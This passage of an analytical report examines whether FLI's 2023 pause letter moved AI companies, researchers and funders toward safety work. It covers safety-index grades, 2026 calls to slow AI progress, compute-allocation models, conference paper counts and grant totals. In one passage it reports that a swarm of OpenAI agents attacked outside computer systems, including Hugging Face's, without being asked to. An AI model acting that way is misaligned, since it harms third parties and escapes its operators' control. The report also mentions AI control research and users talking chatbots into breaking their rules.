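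OpenAI's rise is surprising because it closed its Superalignment team, but closing a team doesn't necessarily end the work. Anthropic's fall may have a harmless explanation. If a company publishes ten safety posts and five others one year, then 15 safety posts and 25 others the next, safety's share drops from 67% to 38% even though the company has published 50% more safety work. According to the analysis, Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal, and the levels at the three companies are hard to compare because a blog post and a paper are very different units. A title also may not show what a piece of research is for.

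FLI now grades the companies in its AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table compares five companies' grades in that edition with their grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The newer grades and scores come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A score of 4.0 is an A.

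| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |

The three leading companies improved a little or not at all. The industry's weakest area was "existential safety", where no company scored above a C−. One reviewer objected that interpretability and the monitoring of models' reasoning only detect problems, and "detection is not prevention". This objection also applies to FLI's 2023 letter, which asked for interpretable systems.

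FLI has an interest in these grades because it wrote the letter, and Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, helped draft it. The panel scores companies independently and FLI publishes the method, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The index measures safety practices such as risk assessment, whistleblower policies and published frameworks, so a company could raise its grade by writing better policies without changing its research.

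### The calls to slow down in 2026

The companies' language changed abruptly in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that over a thousand employees of frontier companies, including some senior executives, then signed a statement warning that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

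On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly and use the time to advance alignment. His reasons were the OpenAI incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching agreements with authoritarian governments.

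This is close to the refocusing demand, but Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Like Belrose's argument against a pause, his argument holds for failures that only capable models show, such as a misbehaving swarm of agents, but it works less well for interpretability. In October 2023 Anthropic's own researchers published a method for finding meaningful features in a tiny language model, and by May 2024 they had applied the same method to one of the company's commercial models.

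Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). This was a change from his position in April 2023. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

Critics doubted that the companies would act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He too questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Frontier companies will have to earn a profit on that investment, which means outpacing their competitors.

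The best evidence on actual speed comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks from mid-August. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. Readers can't fully check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The comparison is with the previous year, so it shows how much capability research had sped up before anyone tried to slow it, but not whether Anthropic eased off after Amodei's essay.

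Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when AI's contribution makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has.

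OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies adopt capability limits tied to their progress in safety research. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. The proposal resembles the promise that Anthropic gave up in February, except that competitors would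 make it together.

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The White House has meanwhile obtained commitments with deadlines. On 29 September, companies signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadline may matter most for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A requirement to have a team changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which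 already have safety researchers. It would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lacked compute.

### Where more safety compute would come from

A laboratory can do more safety research without refocusing in the letter's sense. In Gan's model, a frontier laboratory starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Taking extra safety compute from capability research would be refocusing, but taking it from customers would not, because capability research would stay as large as before.

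An announcement that a company is spending more on safety is poor evidence of refocusing unless the company also gives safety's share of the total. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that keeps safety at 5% of its compute doubles its safety compute in six months without changing its priorities.

In the model, half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from observing models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If customers give up enough compute to raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, the laboratory learns about 1.36 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8/5)). Halving capability research instead would slow it to about 71% of its normal pace for a given model and amount of compute, and would delay the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress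 by about four months.

Once customers have made that contribution, Gan finds that each further unit of compute reduces risk 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But slowing that research makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished. If customers could use all of that compute at once, they are the better source of extra safety compute. If they could use none of it, capability research should contribute too.

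The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. If its share is above about 64%, it becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use everything it releases. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that capability research's share there is above 64%. The margin is thin because not all of that 73% is capability research. If safety takes 6% of it, or about four percentage points, the conclusion holds only if other uses, such as staff's everyday work with the company's models, take no more than about five points.

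## What funders and researchers did, and whether the letter was the cause

Conferences publish the papers they accept, so outsiders can see what researchers work on much more easily than what companies do internally. In 2026 a group of researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

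| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences to meet each year. Safety's share is similar at all three, so 8.3% is probably close to the full-year figure.

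### A larger share of a larger field

Between 2022 and 2026 the number of safety papers grew about 21-fold, while the number of other papers grew 2.2-fold. If safety had kept its 2022 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 115 safety papers instead of 999. Growth of the field alone therefore does not explain the increase.

Most of the growth in research went to subjects other than safety. The conferences accepted 6,981 more papers in 2026 than in 2022, and 951 of the additional papers, or about one in seven, were about safety. For the complete years from 2022 to 2025, the share was about one in ten. FLI had asked for research to turn from one aim to another, but the field did not cut back on other work to make room for safety.

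Some of those other subjects are not capability research. FLI wanted systems to be accurate, interpretable, transparent and robust, yet the classification puts many papers on false answers, reliability and explainability outside its safety class. It therefore understates how much research in any one year was of the kind FLI wanted, and it may overstate the growth. If these excluded papers made up 5% of the total in both 2022 and 2026, adding them would raise the 2022 share from 1.0% to 6.0% and the 2026 share from 8.3% to 13.3%. The share would then have slightly more than doubled, instead of growing more than eightfold.

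Interpretability is the largest subject among the 2,328 papers classed as safety, with 657 papers. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the defence of models against inputs designed to fool them. Some of the papers classed as safety also help make models more capable, including many on alignment training, the subject of about a fifth of the total. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can also count a change in wording as a change in research, if researchers now describe similar work in the language of safety.

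Counting conference papers also misses a good deal of safety research, because much of it appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. The classification found just nine papers on AI control, the study of how to keep a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Yet one funder recently recommended giving more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that specializes in AI control.

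The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers academic publishing much more widely. It also uses a broader definition, which includes research directly concerned with making AI systems do their intended jobs with "minimal adverse side effects". ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, with the annual number roughly quadrupling. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field also grew. The count ends just before the steepest rise at the conferences, so the two sets of figures are compatible. ETO's newer data for 2019 to 2024 show that safety articles by authors in China grew 365% and those by American authors 66%, although the Americans still published more.

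The number of people working in AI safety has grown more slowly than the number of conference papers. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so technical staff doubled and non-technical staff increased fivefold. The estimate covers people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics and includes some employees who do other things. It can't be compared with the figure of roughly 100 people in FLI's policy brief, which used a narrower definition.

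### Public money

The largest American programme that looks like an answer to the letter predates it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals, on 27 February 2023, 23 days before the letter's date. A post announcing the call, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, mentions a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed $5 million.

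NSF refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of better performance, a restriction FLI had not made. NSF's example was "accuracy on standard tasks", so work on accuracy, the first item on FLI's list, would not have qualified by itself. The programme also had little to do with the state-of-the-art systems FLI had in mind. Its first $10.9 million went to 11 projects, most of them on robots, self-driving cars, power grids and similar systems. Only two appear to be about generative models.

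Britain's main grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025, more than two years after the letter. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, launched it with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million for 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects come from economics and mathematics as well as computer science. One, at Yale and MIT, studies how to design rules and incentives for AI systems.

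The £27 million is only partly British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of it, and other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. UK AISI announced in February that a second round would open in the summer, but later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

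The Alignment Project gives academics computing power as well as money, but it is a one-off fund of £27 million, part of it from companies. That is modest compared with what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had requested, which was a quarter of the resources of new national laboratories. FLI's policy brief also called for national agencies that could require impact assessments and enforce the results. FLI endorsed a plan by the economist Anton Korinek that would have made such an agency a regulator. AISI tests models and pays for research but has no comparable powers.

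### Companies and philanthropists

On 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four companies announced a fund for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) describes it as a joint $10 million effort with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, though philanthropists, including FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also contributed. The fund distributed its money slowly. The organisation managing it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) names a second group of recipients, 11 projects sharing just over $5 million. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects.

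Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, entered the field later. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models. For 2026 the foundation invited proposals for larger grants, of up to $5 million or more, in a programme called "Science of Trustworthy AI". It funds this safety work alongside its other AI grants, most of which support beneficial uses of AI or faster progress in capabilities.

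Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder, but its grants for technical safety research fell at first. A tally of its public database found $28 million in such grants for 2024, less than in 2022. About two thirds of that paid for evaluations and benchmarks, and funding for everything else had fallen by around 80%. Staffing may be one reason, since only one employee was then working mainly on grants for technical research projects. But if the letter had persuaded the foundation to spend much more on such research, the increase should have begun to show in 2024.

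The increase came in 2025. In February of that year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals technical AI safety research* (2025) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical work and noted that many researchers had moved into safety over the previous few years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation's total commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. That is more than $11 million a day, and the companies' fund has had about $11 million in total. The foundation's largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

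Other donors are giving more too. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of the field's main funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so for 2026, with some double counting. The newcomers include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, with an estimated $250 million. Many of these figures are guesses from public information, but they suggest that the big expansion comes three years after the letter.

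The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was funding the kind of research it asked others to do long before the letter. It ran safety grant programmes in 2015, 2018 and 2021 and added technical fellowships in 2022. Its largest programme for this research, $25 million over several years, also dates from 2021, when Max Tegmark presented it on the institute's podcast. But FLI never provided a large share of the field's funding. The acknowledgements of the conference safety papers credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and FLI eight times.

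Most safety papers now have no visible connection to any of these donors or to the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would hardly change the result. The specialist organisations publish more every year, but researchers elsewhere have increased their output much faster.

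### Was it the letter?

If the letter changed what researchers and funders did, the change would have begun after March 2023 and been most visible in work on the properties FLI named. Some of the people who changed course might also have cited the letter as a reason.

The timing of the papers seems to fit the idea that the letter had an effect. From 2019 to 2022, the number of safety papers grew by about 75% a year. At that rate, the conferences would have accepted about 150 in 2024 and 450 in 2026, but they accepted 370 and 999. The projection is rough because the earlier trend starts from only nine papers, but something evidently sped up the field's growth.

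The letter could not have influenced the papers at ICLR 2023 or ICML 2023, which were submitted in September 2022 and January 2023. The NeurIPS deadline fell in May, eight weeks after the letter's date, which is too soon for most new projects. The 2024 conferences were the first at which the letter could have had much effect, and the share of papers on safety nearly tripled that year.

The letter's effect is hard to isolate because several other things happened in the same period. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although none of them had signed FLI's letter. The Bletchley summit followed in November.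 A researcher who began a safety project in the summer of 2023 could have been responding to the letter, ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the extinction statement, and annual totals don't separate the effects of these events.

ChatGPT has an advantage as an explanation because it changed what researchers could do as well as what they worried about. Millions of people were suddenly using a system that made things up and that they could talk into breaking its rules. Anyone with an internet connection could study those failures, and companies needed to fix them. One count of preprints found 25 papers in 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to make ChatGPT follow instructions, and 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers had developed the method, but by then it was a standard way to build products. Commercial demand can also explain much of the conference research on safeguards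 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

It explains interpretability less well, since few customers pay to know what happens inside a model. But interpretability was growing quickly before the letter. The same count found 34 preprints on its main methods in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025. The number doubled from 2020 to 2021 and then grew by an average of about 75% a year, so there is no sign overall that growth sped up after the letter. Grants don't explain the growth either. A separate tally found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, though it probably missed money that organisations spent on the subject from their general budgets.

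"Loyal" is the most useful of FLI's words for tracing the letter's influence, because the others were already in common use. The classification's 17 subjects for safety papers do not include loyalty. Papers on it may be filed under alignment training or elsewhere, but the letter does not seem to have created a recognisable field of loyalty research.

Headcounts suggest that growth in technical safety research sped up modestly. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the researcher behind the 2025 estimate projected that 484 people would be doing this work in 2025, and later counted 620, or 28% more. Some of the difference may come from finding groups that the first count had missed. Compared with that projection, all the events of 2023 together added at most 136 people at these organisations. The letter is more likely to have influenced non-technical work, which sped up around 2023, but its demand to refocus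 research was not about policy and advocacy.

Funders give reasons other than the letter for what they did. Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, attributes the recent expansion to faster AI progress, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and the prospect of new donors. Schmidt Sciences called safety research underfunded and existing tests inadequate. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, British ministers argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. None of these announcements mentions the letter. This is weaker evidence against its influence than it may seem, because officials rarely credit campaigners in press releases and few funders would cite a three-year-old petition even if it had once impressed them. The evidence that the letter was not the cause is clearer for NSF,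 whose programme was already open when the letter was published.

The letter could have had some influence on the companies, given the dates, but their leaders' statements are evidence against it. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team 15 weeks after the letter, and by then Altman had criticised the letter and signed the extinction statement. Amodei based his call for slower progress on the events of 2026.

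The letter may still have helped indirectly, by making the risks of AI a respectable subject for politicians and executives. Most of the signatories interviewed by the two MIT students had wanted it to attract attention, and the Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* claims only that the letter "caused a global debate". That debate may have made the extinction statement easier to sign and the Bletchley summit easier to hold, and the British institute founded around the time of the summit later funded 60 alignment projects. This is plausible, but ChatGPT could have led to the same events without the letter.

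A better test would compare what signatories published after March 2023 with what similar researchers who did not sign published. Even that comparison could mislead, because signatories were probably more interested in safety to begin with.
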